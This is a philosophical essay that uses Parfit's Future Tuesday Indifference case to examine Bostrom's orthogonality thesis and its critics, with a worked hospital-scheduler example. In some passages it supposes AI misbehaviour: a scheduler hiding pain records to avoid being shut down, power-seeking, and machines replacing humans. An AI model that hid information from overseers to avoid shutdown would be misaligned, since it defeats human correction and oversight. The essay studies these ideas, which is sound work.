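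This difference between money and agony seems a more serious problem than the circularity. Sobel says in a footnote that a narrower principle, about avoiding agony only, would be enough to answer Parfit, though he assumes that something more general would explain it. If only the narrower principle is plausible, we need to know why a future desire to escape agony matters now when a future desire for money does not. The natural answer is that agony is worse, which is also what an objectivist would say.

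### Shemmer's stable policies

Shemmer is a currentist, but he thinks other currentists fail to explain part of our experience. Many people believe they should look after their future health even when they would much rather do something else, and they regard giving in as weakness. A policy can help. Shemmer's example is someone who has decided never to drink more than two glasses of wine with friends. When a friend on the way to the bar asks whether he wants a third, he has no time to think and does well to stick to his rule. But if the conversation turns to drinking policies and he has time to reconsider the rule carefully, a currentist will say his decision should depend on what he wants now, and he may want the wine.

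Shemmer's solution is to give some policies what he calls constitutional protection. A constitution overrides ordinary laws, and legislators need a special majority to amend it. Similarly, some of our desires do not count as grounds for breaking or abandoning a protected policy, even while we are reconsidering it. He argues that what seems to matter to us at the moment often differs from what really matters to us, which gives us a reason to follow policies that limit the effect of the mistake. How stable these policies should be varies from person to person, so on his view future concerns have authority for some people some of the time.

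Shemmer's proposal would help someone whose indifference was a lapse. A woman who has always taken her future pain seriously might find one Monday that she doesn't care about the next day's operation. A protected policy could give her a reason to reschedule it despite how she feels. Parfit's man has no such policy and no underlying concern about future Tuesdays, so on this proposal he may have no reason to book his operation for Wednesday instead.

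Shemmer can accept this result because he doesn't think that future agony always provides a present reason. He points out that people treat their own futures very differently, and that we don't usually think them irrational for it. But most of this variation is in how much weight people give to the future. A smoker who heavily discounts the risk of lung cancer may still agree that the suffering would be some reason to stop. The Tuesday man gives his suffering on future Tuesdays no weight, and we can infer little about whether that is reasonable from our tolerance of smokers.

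### Coherence among ends

Smith argues that a subjectivist can criticise the Tuesday man's desires as a set. On Sobel's account of the argument, the man draws an arbitrary distinction between Tuesdays and other days, which makes his desires less coherent and unified than they could be. If ideal deliberation makes a person's desires more coherent, it would lead the man to care about pain on Tuesdays too. Parfit replied that calling the distinction arbitrary assumes that we have reason to care less about an ordeal if it is less painful, but not because of its date. Those are claims about object-given reasons, which subjectivists reject. Sobel thinks this reply begs the question. If a future desire can give us a reason to want something now, that reason is object-given by Parfit's own definition, even though it depends on a desire.

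Even if Smith is entitled to require coherence, the man could also meet the requirement by becoming indifferent to agony on every day of the week. A subjectivist might respond that he should make the smallest change that removes the inconsistency. He gives pain a weight of 1 on six days and 0 on Tuesdays, so he would have to change only one weight to care about every day, but six to care about none. But which change is smallest depends on the weights a person starts with. A woman who minded pain only on Tuesdays could most easily become consistent by ceasing to mind it at all, and hardly anyone would say this made her more rational. Consistency doesn't settle ethics more generally either, since, as Chappell notes in *Knowing What Matters*, someone might hold any number of logically consistent moral worldviews.

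In *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, Smith gives a more ambitious argument that does not rely on treating like cases alike. He takes a rational agent to have the capacities to believe things for good reasons and to satisfy its desires. These can interfere with each other, as when someone believes something because he wants it to be true. Smith argues that they fit together fully only in an agent that wants, as ends in themselves, not to interfere with anyone's exercise of these capacities, now or in the future, and to help ensure that everyone has them. Since agony makes it impossible to think and act properly, such an agent would also want to avoid agony. If the argument works, it reaches Parfit's conclusion about agony without starting from the claim that agony provides reasons.

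The argument would count against the Tuesday man, because agony disrupts thought and action on Tuesdays as much as on other days. But it seems to identify the wrong feature as what makes agony bad. A general anaesthetic also stops a patient from thinking or acting, so on this argument an hour of agony and an hour of painless unconsciousness are bad in the same way. The argument also doesn't show why the man should mind an unpleasant pain that leaves his mind clear. Smith says he has not set out all the arguments needed to make his proposal fully convincing. The hardest step to justify may be the move from a conflict within one agent to a concern for everyone else's capacities.

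### A coherent machine with a strange end

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a forum post, applies the Tuesday case to superintelligence. It argues that the man would start to care equally about every day if he were fully rational, and extends the argument to a mind ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann. A subjectivist would first ask which requirement of rationality would cause this change.

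If the hospital scheduling system that gives no weight to patients' pain on Tuesdays has perfectly consistent preferences, and is the kind of thing that can have reasons, Street's thesis implies that it is making no mistake. Indy's calm doesn't make this easier to accept, because the pain belongs to the patients, who are not detached from it. But on Street's thesis, the patients' and staff's own concerns still give them excellent reasons to replace the system.

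Sobel's principle gives the system no reason to change its schedules if its concerns will always stay the same. The patients' wish to be out of pain is not one of the system's own future concerns, so the principle does not make it a reason for the system. But if the hospital plans to correct the Tuesday weighting next month, the system will then have reasons to prevent pain on Tuesdays. By Sobel's principle, it already has some reason to prepare for them, for example by not booking painful operations for Tuesdays after the correction. A program that simply minimises pain according to its present weights will not respond to this reason.

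Shemmer's proposal would apply only if the system had something like a broader concern for its patients and the Tuesday exception distorted that concern. A protected policy of caring about patients could then count against the exception. If the exception is simply part of what the system wants, there is no broader concern for such a policy to protect.

Smith's later argument has the most demanding implications. A scheduler with perfectly consistent preferences would still not be fully coherent in his sense, because it lacks a concern for other agents' ability to think and act. So a fully coherent machine may be able to have any end at all if coherence means only consistent preferences, but not if it means what Smith means. Coherence in Smith's sense has some connection with ability, since a planner that believed whatever suited its desires would plan badly. But the scheduler can avoid that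 just by keeping its own beliefs accurate. It can predict exactly how much its patients will suffer on Tuesday, and use the prediction to fill the operating theatre, without wanting to spare them any of that suffering.

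## Bostrom's view that planning skill fits almost any final end

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues that a machine could be extremely good at planning and still have an end as odd as the Tuesday-blind hospital scheduler's. Such a machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever, or making as many paperclips as possible.

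Bostrom calls this view the orthogonality thesis. Orthogonal lines meet at right angles, and Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Each point represents a logically possible agent, and the thesis says that agents can vary freely along both axes. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this picture is rough because goals have no natural order along a line.

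Bostrom says "more or less any" goal because some combinations of intelligence and final goal may be impossible. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for very complex motivations. An agent's goals may also have to play a part in how it makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. Storing a declaration of human rights in a thermostat's memory, for example, does not give the thermostat the goal of protecting those rights. Other combinations may be possible but not last, since an intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent.

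In 2012 Bostrom called these constraints weak, but he left that word out of the same passage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), a blog post that compares the two versions, argues that the limits are severe enough to defeat the thesis, because any given mind is too small for countless possible goals and countless others would undermine themselves in practice. This is a good objection to the claim that every goal fits every level of intelligence, but Bostrom claims less than that. His limits exclude goals that are too complicated or that interfere with the agent's intelligence, but they never exclude a goal because it is senseless.

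The Tuesday man's pattern of concern is quite simple, since it only adds an exception for future Tuesdays to an ordinary concern about pain. Concern for human welfare is much more complicated, and Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine whose final goal is to count sand than one with human-like values. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI ruin* restates his thesis for "any compact goal", and the Tuesday preference is easily compact enough to qualify.

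### Why Bostrom writes about intelligence

Bostrom writes about intelligence rather than rationality in the thick sense because he wants to predict what different kinds of systems would do. Suppose we know that a machine's goal is to calculate digits of pi. The better it is at planning, the more confident we can be that it will find an effective way to get more computers. Learning that its goal is irrational would not help us predict its behavior, unless the irrationality somehow led the machine to drop the goal.

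Bostrom considers the Tuesday man as a possible counterexample. If no fully rational agent could have his preference, and intelligence includes full rationality, then no highly intelligent agent could have it. Bostrom replies that he doesn't need to decide whether the man is irrational, as long as we grant that the man is "not necessarily unintelligent". This reply removes an objection but doesn't establish the thesis, because imagining the man as a good planner is no evidence that such an agent could exist.

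A forum post, *The domain of orthogonality*, objects that the man plans well only for some goals. If he wanted to minimise the suffering in his whole life, he would do it very badly, because he would keep arranging agony for Tuesdays. But if he really wanted that, he would not be indifferent to Tuesdays. The indifferent man knows exactly how much a Tuesday operation hurts, so he could also minimise another patient's lifetime suffering if someone paid him to. The objection applies better to an agent that cannot detect pain on Tuesdays, because such an agent would do the paid job badly too.

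### If beliefs can motivate

John Danaher discussed the paper on his philosophy blog in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality* (2012), where he sets out an objection based on motivation. Suppose that more intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs, including moral beliefs, and that accurate moral beliefs motivate whoever holds them. Then there are some goals that a sufficiently intelligent agent could not have. Hume's theory of motivation would block this argument, since Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot motivate action. Because the theory is controversial, Bostrom describes three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true without it:

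- An agent could have standing desires strong enough to override any motivation that its beliefs produce.
- An agent could become arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
- Someone could build a system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs and desires, and make it pursue any given goal.

Danaher doubts that a desire could always override a moral belief, because he thinks a moral belief provides a decisive reason to act and would therefore motivate very strongly. This doesn't follow, since many people believe they have decisive reason to stop smoking but keep smoking anyway. He is more persuasive about the alien system, where he points out that Bostrom's suggestion works only if someone could make such a system pursue any final goal, which is what Bostrom's critics doubt.

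Bostrom's best suggestion is that a highly intelligent system may lack the motivating beliefs. Danaher objected in 2012 that skill in choosing means must include an ability to form accurate beliefs. He was less sure two years later, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014). Bostrom only has to claim that a superintelligent machine might not form true beliefs on every subject, which Danaher calls a harder claim to defeat. True beliefs help a planner when they bear on achieving its ends. The hospital scheduler needs true beliefs about how long each operation takes, but a belief that agony on Tuesdays is bad would not help it schedule them.

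Bostrom says that even if there are objective moral facts that motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, an agent might plan impeccably yet lack some other faculty needed for full rationality or for comprehending those facts. *The domain of orthogonality* accepts that such an agent is possible but argues that the missing faculty would limit what it could achieve. People act partly on their moral beliefs, so an agent that did not comprehend morality would be worse at predicting them and would struggle with any goal that people might resist.

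However, a planner can predict moral behaviour without comprehending morality in Bostrom's sense. To foresee that the nurses will refuse to carry out a cruel schedule, it must know what nurses consider cruel but need not understand why cruelty is wrong, just as an atheist can work out when the churches will be full. The forum post allows that such implicit knowledge of morality might not motivate a planner.

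### Is the thesis true by definition?

Danaher also accused Bostrom of playing "a dubious definitional game" with the Tuesday case. Danaher argued that if the man's attitude is impossible to sustain, that is because someone very good at prediction and planning could not sustain it, so Bostrom cannot dismiss the example by saying that he means only those skills by "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021) make a related charge in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, that the case for worrying about superintelligence uses "intelligence" in two senses.

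Bostrom's definition settles less than Danaher's charge implies. Two things can be defined separately even if some combinations of them are impossible. We define height without mentioning weight, for example, but nobody is two metres tall and weighs five kilograms. So even if "intelligence" means only instrumental rationality, it is still an open question whether a great deal of it is compatible with every final end. Danaher suspects that a superb planner could not stay indifferent to future Tuesdays. This suspicion contradicts Bostrom's thesis even when "intelligence" is used in Bostrom's sense, so the definition cannot have ruled it out. But Danaher has little evidence for it. He suggests that the indifference may be inconsistent with the other desires of the man in Parfit's case, or with the man's beliefs about his future existence, but says he has no idea whether anyone could create a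 superintelligent agent with this attitude.

Leonard Dung says in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that to undermine the thesis, an opponent must show that an agent cannot have or acquire some abilities without particular final goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) comes close to claiming this. It rejects an absolute separation between intelligence and values on the grounds that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may be true of organisms but not of machines, since an engineer might be able to build the same abilities and direct them at something else. It is still the right kind of objection, because it concerns how minds acquire their abilities rather than what to call them.

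The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim. The weak form says that if a goal is computationally tractable, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in how it reflects on itself. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. If the strong form is true, an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan at least as well as we would for the money.

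We can adapt this test to the Tuesday case. If a rich eccentric pays a hospital administrator to arrange his treatment as the Tuesday man would want it, her job is strange but not difficult. The strong form would be false if an agent with the man's preference could keep it only by failing to notice how pointless it was, and if this failure made the agent a worse planner than the administrator. Yudkowsky says he means the thesis to be true in practice, not by definition. According to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubts the thesis because he thinks there is a significant chance that only some tractable goals can remain stable in powerful systems that reflect on themselves.

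### Armstrong's argument

Bostrom's paper mostly answers objections to the thesis. Stuart Armstrong, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to give a positive argument for it in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He first concedes that the thesis is false if we take it literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to impress people who want the agent to be much less efficient. Others are so complicated that an agent might need twenty years to check what its goal was. Armstrong sets these aside and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

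His first examples are idealised agents. We can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, a number that rises when the agent advances the goal. AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that maximises its reward signal, whatever the signal tracks. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes it as the most intelligent agent possible, if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. No computer could run AIXI, but its definition applies equally to a reward that tracks paperclips and one that tracks painless Wednesdays.

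This shows that an ideal planner can pursue any signal, which may not be the same as being able to have any final end. Yudkowsky notes that AIXI-tl, a computable variant, can only have goals that are direct functions of its sensory data, so it would be hard to give it the goal of creating diamonds in the outside world. He thinks some other design could have that goal, and the thesis does not require every design to suit every goal.

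Armstrong next considers agents that could physically exist. He imagines giving an AIXI-like agent the task of designing a real-world agent to achieve some goal G. With its vast intelligence it would find the most effective design there is. The designer is impossible, but its design is not. A sceptic could reply that for some goals even the best possible design may be a poor one. Armstrong therefore lists what the sceptic would have to believe about at least one goal G, including that:

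- no efficient real-world algorithm could have goal G;
- a human society that was highly motivated to design one would fail, even with a million years and huge resources;
- a rich human society could not achieve G itself, however much it wanted to;
- no pattern of training and no evolutionary pressure could produce a highly efficient agent that pursued G.

Armstrong thinks the claim that a society could not achieve G runs counter to everything we know about human nature. In the Tuesday case, a rich society could certainly run its hospitals to minimise pain on every day except Tuesday. The sceptic may reply that the staff would do this only for their wages and would still have ordinary ends. But Armstrong treats the society itself as the agent. He says informally that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, and by that standard the society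 has the goal whatever its members privately want.

Armstrong then asks what goals humans could give to an AI, assuming that they can build one as capable as a human. Some designs contain a separate utility function, which scores outcomes, and engineers could replace it with another. Neural networks and many other systems do not work like this, so he suggests that engineers could instead copy human goals, which include those of saints and serial killers, or turn instrumental goals into final ones. Someone with a gun to his head may do almost anything the gunman wants without becoming less intelligent. Armstrong proposes combining gunman and victim in one system, where a simple part measures progress towards G and punishes a clever part whose main goal is to survive. The system as a whole would pursue G, even if the clever part never cared about it.

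Superhuman machines are the hardest case, because the process that creates them might not be able to produce every possible goal. Armstrong considers it very unlikely that they would all converge on a few goals, partly because designers who expected this would try to prevent it. He admits that his argument is weaker against the claim that such machines could not have certain large categories of goals.

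One of his arguments relies on an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. If people could build one, they could connect it to a human-level agent with goal G. The agent would ask what each possible action would lead to and choose the one that best achieved G. Together they would be a superintelligent agent with that goal, so anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must also deny that an Oracle is possible. Even if a wise Oracle refused to answer questions that served a bad goal, as a sceptic might expect, it would still be able to predict the answers.

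Armstrong thinks he has made the thesis more likely for agents we could build, but he doesn't claim to have proved it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that neither he nor Bostrom shows much about how likely a capable machine is to have bad goals. Most developers want machines that are compatible with human life. If these are about as easy to build as any others, most highly capable machines may have humane goals, and Armstrong's argument gives us no reason to think otherwise.

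Bostrom advises designers to work on an AI's goals directly, because high intelligence does not guarantee good ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that if agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, nobody should be extremely confident before deploying a very capable agent that it will not do so. Danaher objected to Bostrom's thesis but recommended in 2014 that we proceed for the time being as if it were true, because the philosophical questions are unsettled and the risks are large.

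### A scheduler that ignores Tuesdays

The hospital scheduler is a simple example of a system with a replaceable utility function. Suppose that patients A, B and C each need an operation, and the hospital can do one operation a day on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The system predicts how much pain each patient would feel on each day:

| Patient | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 3 |
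| B | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 20 | 4 |

It gives each schedule a cost, where *w* is the weight of a day and *p* is the pain of the patient who has the operation on that day:

cost = *w*(Mon) × *p*(Mon) + *w*(Tue) × *p*(Tue) + *w*(Wed) × *p*(Wed)

The system works out this cost for every possible schedule and picks the lowest. An ordinary scheduler gives all three days a weight of 1. The Tuesday-blind scheduler gives Tuesday a weight of 0 and the other days a weight of 1. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible schedules:

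| Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Cost counting every day | Cost ignoring Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | 11 | 6 |
| A | C | B | 23 | 3 |
| B | A | C | 14 | 8 |
| B | C | A | 27 | 7 |
| C | A | B | 10 | 4 |
| C | B | A | 11 | 6 |

The ordinary scheduler operates on C on Monday, A on Tuesday and B on Wednesday, for a total pain of 10. The Tuesday-blind scheduler operates on A on Monday, C on Tuesday and B on Wednesday. It calculates a total pain of 3 because it leaves out C's pain of 20 on Tuesday, but the actual total is 23.

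Both schedulers search the same six schedules in the same way, and only one number in their instructions differs. The zero does not make longer lists harder to schedule either. There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten patients to ten days, but programmers have methods that are much faster than checking every schedule, and these methods work with any table of numbers. A better search method would help both schedulers, so it would make the Tuesday-blind one more reliable at finding schedules like the one that puts C in agony.

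The two schedulers might still come to know different things. The Tuesday-blind one doesn't use the Tuesday column in the prediction table. Bostrom notes that, in formal models, information that will never affect an agent's decisions has no value to it. So if the scheduler had to gather its own data, it would have no reason to find out how much operations hurt on Tuesdays, unless that pain affected something it counted, such as how patients felt on Wednesday. It could therefore remain ignorant of Tuesday's pain, and would then schedule badly if the hospital changed the weight on that pain to 1.

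The example shows that one search procedure can serve both objectives, but not that a system would learn the same things from both. Dung leaves open the broader question of whether many different goals could all be used to train the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would have. The example is also an unusually easy case because the weight is a separate number that an engineer can edit. Armstrong accepts that the thesis is trivially true of such systems, but a neural network may have no such number.

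### If the machine feels no pain

Parfit's Agony Argument starts from a person's reason to avoid his own future agony. It applies to Parfit's man, who will have the operation himself, but not to the scheduler, which will feel nothing. If the scheduler has any reason to spare patient C, it must be a reason to care about someone else's pain, and philosophers disagree more about whether everyone has reasons of that kind.

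The man also knows what pain is like. He minds it on Wednesdays and has lived through many Tuesdays, so we cannot explain his indifference by saying that he doesn't know what he is choosing. The scheduler, by contrast, stores C's pain as the number 20, and it would run the same way if the table listed litres of fuel instead of pain. It may therefore be unaware of the reason to spare C.

None of this affects Bostrom's claim about ability, which requires only that the system plan well. But it does mean that the scheduler example cannot settle Danaher's doubt about the man. If a skilled human planner would find it hard to stay indifferent to future Tuesdays, that is probably because he would repeatedly suffer agony he had arranged, and would remember it when he next made plans. The scheduler has no such experiences, and its indifference will last as long as the zero stays in its code.

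## The view that high intelligence includes judging ends

The hospital scheduler's code has no step for evaluating whether Tuesdays ought to count, so it may be a poor model of a machine with far more than human intelligence. People sometimes ask whether what they want is worth wanting. Some philosophers expect a mind that surpassed us in every other kind of thinking to surpass us in this one too, and to notice what is wrong with ignoring pain on Tuesdays.

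One can define intelligence so that it includes judging ends. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call the view that intelligence is only a means to whatever ends an agent has the "instrumentality thesis". They regard this view as a choice that reflects values, because one could equally count working out which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence. They ask whether we want completely subservient machines or machines that can question the goals people give them. That is a good question about what to build, but a definition cannot settle whether agents that plan well also judge ends well.

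### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon approach the matter through the usual argument that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction. They reconstruct it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

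The second premise is the orthogonality thesis without Bostrom's "more or less". Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true if read charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, a superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, which they call general intelligence. In the second, intelligence is skill at finding means to given goals, which they call instrumental intelligence. If they are right, the argument is invalid, because its conclusion depends on the word having the same meaning in both premises.

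We can repair the argument by using one meaning throughout, but Müller and Cannon think that it then loses a premise:

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Premise 1 | Premise 2 | The argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| General in premise 1, instrumental in premise 2 | True | True | Invalid |
| General in both | True | Doubtful | Valid, but premise 2 lacks support |
| Instrumental in both | Doubtful | True | Valid, but premise 1 lacks support |

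Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't help defend the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis would then hold for only one part of a superintelligence's abilities.

On the first reading, "intelligence" means general intelligence. A person with general intelligence who was brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether this was a good way to spend a life, and could stop. Anyone defending the second premise must therefore claim that a superintelligence could not or would not reflect on its goals, would never revise them, or would not act on the revised goals. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, and they see no reason why something more intelligent would not.

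Now suppose it means instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, threatens nobody because it knows nothing about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, an improved version would have to think beyond the game and realise, for example, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider frame. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They think only a machine with something like the general's ability could threaten humanity. But a machine that could see the advantages of bribery could presumably also see that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to assume that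 its thinking would widen just enough to make it dangerous and then stop.

We can imagine a hospital scheduler of this more capable kind that hides Tuesday's pain records because it works out that the director would shut it down if she read them. Müller and Cannon would ask why a machine that understands the director so well never considers whether she would be right to do so.

### Häggström's reply

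In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) answers that all intelligence is instrumental, because he cannot think of any part of it that would serve no goal. He accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, because people can. He also accepts that it would act on any new goal it adopted, because AI researchers use "goal" to mean whatever a system acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect, but he denies that reflection would normally change its final goal.

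His reason is that comparing two goals requires a standard. Suppose a machine designed to make as many paperclips as possible is considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead. While it decides, its goal is still paperclips, so it judges each option by how many paperclips would result, and it will almost always keep its goal. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to smash the paperclip maximiser unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser then changes its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

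The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its narrow concern with paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips, but must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". This answer is too convenient, because it would let him explain away any machine that abandoned its apparent goal. Häggström admits that it is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what his opponents doubt.

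He also challenges the idea that some thoughts would be inaccessible to the Go machine. A superintelligence could consider any claim that we can, but being able to consider a claim does not mean being able to conclude that it is true. Its intelligence would prevent it from concluding, for example, that the moon is made of green cheese. If it cannot conclude that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal, this may be because the claim is false when "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go".

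But people don't use "bad" to mean that, and a superintelligence would know they don't. Häggström therefore tries meanings unrelated to Go, such as breaking the Ten Commandments or reducing the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. The machine could agree that killing everyone is bad in both senses and not care. He thinks it would have to care only if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that discovers them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and concedes that most of his argument fails if it holds.

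Häggström doubts that the Tall Order holds but is not certain, so he thinks Müller and Cannon's objection should lower our estimate of the risk without bringing it to zero. Let *p* be the probability that the Tall Order holds, and *r* the probability of catastrophe if it does not. The total risk is then at least (1 − *p*) × *r*, so if *p* is 0.3, the total risk is at least 70 per cent of *r*. Even if the Tall Order holds, we might not be safe. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and Häggström points out that if pleasure is all that matters, a moral machine might replace us with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

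Müller and Cannon's best evidence is still that human beings change their goals. Häggström suggests that this flexibility may be a sign of confusion: we are unsure what our final goals are, or whether we have any, so we try out different ones until something suits us. Dung suggests that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. On either account, the person who gives up counting sand may never have wanted to count it for its own sake. This is plausible in many cases. But when a woman abandons a lifelong ambition to be famous because she has come to think fame shallow, she seems to have stopped wanting something she used to want for its own sake. If we insist that she must have wanted something deeper all along, we are deciding in advance what the evidence about human beings will show.

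### The authors' answers to critics

One of the paper's authors, posting as VCM and evidently Müller, answered critics in an online discussion. He stressed that the paper examines the best argument for existential risk from AI and does not claim that there is no such risk. When a critic objected that most people who worry about AI say only that it *could* escape human control, he accepted that the argument might not need the stronger claim. He also gave a more formal version with two premises: if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goals, then there is an existential risk, and there is such a prospect. He doubted that a single system could have both properties. He accepted that instrumental intelligence can be more or less general, but thought that a system general enough to threaten humanity would be too general for the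 orthogonality thesis to apply.

VCM interprets the orthogonality thesis much more strongly than Bostrom does, taking it to imply that a machine cannot even consider whether a world with more pleasure and less pain would be better. Dung points out that the thesis is only that intelligence is independent of final goals, not that it is independent of moral reasoning. A paperclip maximiser could therefore be the best ethicist in the world. On this reading, a machine can widen its frame to any extent without changing its final goals, and the scheduler can think carefully about the director's objection and still hide the records.

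Müller and Cannon discuss two ways of rescuing the argument for existential risk. One is to suppose that a machine might have moral insight but no motivation to act on it, which is close to Dung's view. They reply that this is a substantial extra assumption that would need its own defence. The other is to suppose that no goal is better than any other, so reflection could not reveal a better one. They think that people who warn about extinction would then be saying only that it is bad by their own standards, and could not even discuss the matter with someone who had different standards. Häggström calls this a straw man, because he is very sceptical about objective moral truths and still discusses the merits of ethical positions almost every day.

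A critic of Müller and Cannon argued that people revise only their intermediate goals, in light of deeper ones that stay fixed. Müller replied that he and Cannon have no theory of how goals are related, and that an agent might need some fixed goal in order to judge anything. If it does, Häggström's machine will judge every alternative by how many paperclips it produces, and reflection will seldom change its goal. If some standards apply to an agent's goals regardless of what it wants, reflection could change its goals much more, but someone would have to show that any sufficiently intelligent machine would come to use those standards. Müller and Cannon are right that their opponents often don't argue for their position on this, but they don't settle the question themselves.

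### Capacities that may develop together

The philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that good judgement about ends may come from the same source as other cognitive abilities. He describes sensitivity to ethical concerns, roughly, as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of situations, actions, agents and outcomes, and to respond to them appropriately. The pain that patient C will feel on Tuesday is presumably such a feature. In a passage that Dung quotes, Railton hypothesises that this capacity may share a root with the capacity to respond to evidence. If so, ethical sensitivity could be a deep feature of highly intelligent systems, and hard to remove without seriously damaging their ability to solve problems.

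A nurse might notice complications early because she minds when her patients are in pain. If she stopped minding on Tuesdays, she might also start to miss complications on Tuesdays. Railton hypothesises that something similar may be true of intelligent machines. That would explain why we can infer so little about such machines from the simple hospital scheduler, since that program never had to learn what pain is or how to recognise it.

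Part of Railton's evidence, according to Dung, is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. These deficits may show that the two capacities are connected in humans, but not why. One brain system might serve both, or a single early injury might damage two separate systems. We would not know in either case that a machine has to be built the same way. Dung also mentions psychopaths as possible examples of people who understand morality very well but are not moved by it, which would count against a close connection.

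Dung's main reply is that being good at moral reasoning does not give a machine any motive to behave morally. This is a strong objection to anyone who expects moral reasoning alone to improve a machine's goals. It is weaker against Railton, because his definition requires an appropriate response. A machine that detects C's pain and is indifferent to it doesn't have the sensitivity he describes. But a highly intelligent system may not need all of that sensitivity. If it deals with people, it has to detect what they feel in order to predict what they will do. It is much less clear that it has to respond as a decent person would, since a con man may be excellent at recognising loneliness and use that skill to get money from lonely people.

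Railton does not claim that a superintelligence without ethical sensitivity is impossible. As Dung reads him, he is describing what would happen by default. Kiener, in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*, reports that Railton is mainly concerned with the partially intelligent systems we already have, such as those that drive cars, rather than with superintelligence. A tendency is enough for that purpose, because an engineer who wants a car to notice a frightened child and slow down needs to know whether it can learn to do this, not whether every intelligent car would.

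### Can intelligence do without values?

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a paper from August 2026, makes the more sweeping claim that any intelligence needs values to decide what to think about. Animals have many built-in mechanisms that judge things for them, such as the bitter taste that makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. These mechanisms also direct attention. An animal's eyes pick out dangers and opportunities, and the animal ignores most of the rest.

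The paper supports this with an argument about computation. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are roughly 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world offers far more possibilities than a chessboard. The difficulty of picking out the relevant ones is known as the frame problem. The paper concludes that a machine that judged everything by a single goal, such as making paperclips, could never finish its calculations, and that it would need many different values to identify what was relevant.

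Chess programs show why the conclusion does not follow. They don't examine 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences either. They search a limited number of moves and estimate who is winning, partly from the pieces each side has left. Such a program assigns a high value to its queen, but only because queens help to win games. In losing chess, where each player tries to get rid of all his pieces, a program needs different estimates, and programmers can provide them. So an intelligent planner needs ways to judge which steps are promising, but these can all serve one final end, even a strange one. The Tuesday man still has values to guide his attention, and his indifference only removes one consideration.

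According to the paper, large language models avoid the frame problem by learning from human writing which words are likely to come next. Since most writers condemn murder, a model that predicts their words well also picks up their values. The paper argues that such a model, if asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, would never suggest using human bodies as raw material, because nothing in its training would make this a plausible continuation.

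Even if this is true, it explains the model's values by what people have written, not by the model's intelligence. If every writer in history had been indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, the same training would presumably have produced a model that planned with the same indifference. The paper also concedes that AI agents selected for their ability to copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with human ones, and that their intelligence would make them more dangerous. The paper therefore gives some reason to doubt that intelligence could exist without values, but no reason to think that an intelligent agent must have good ones.

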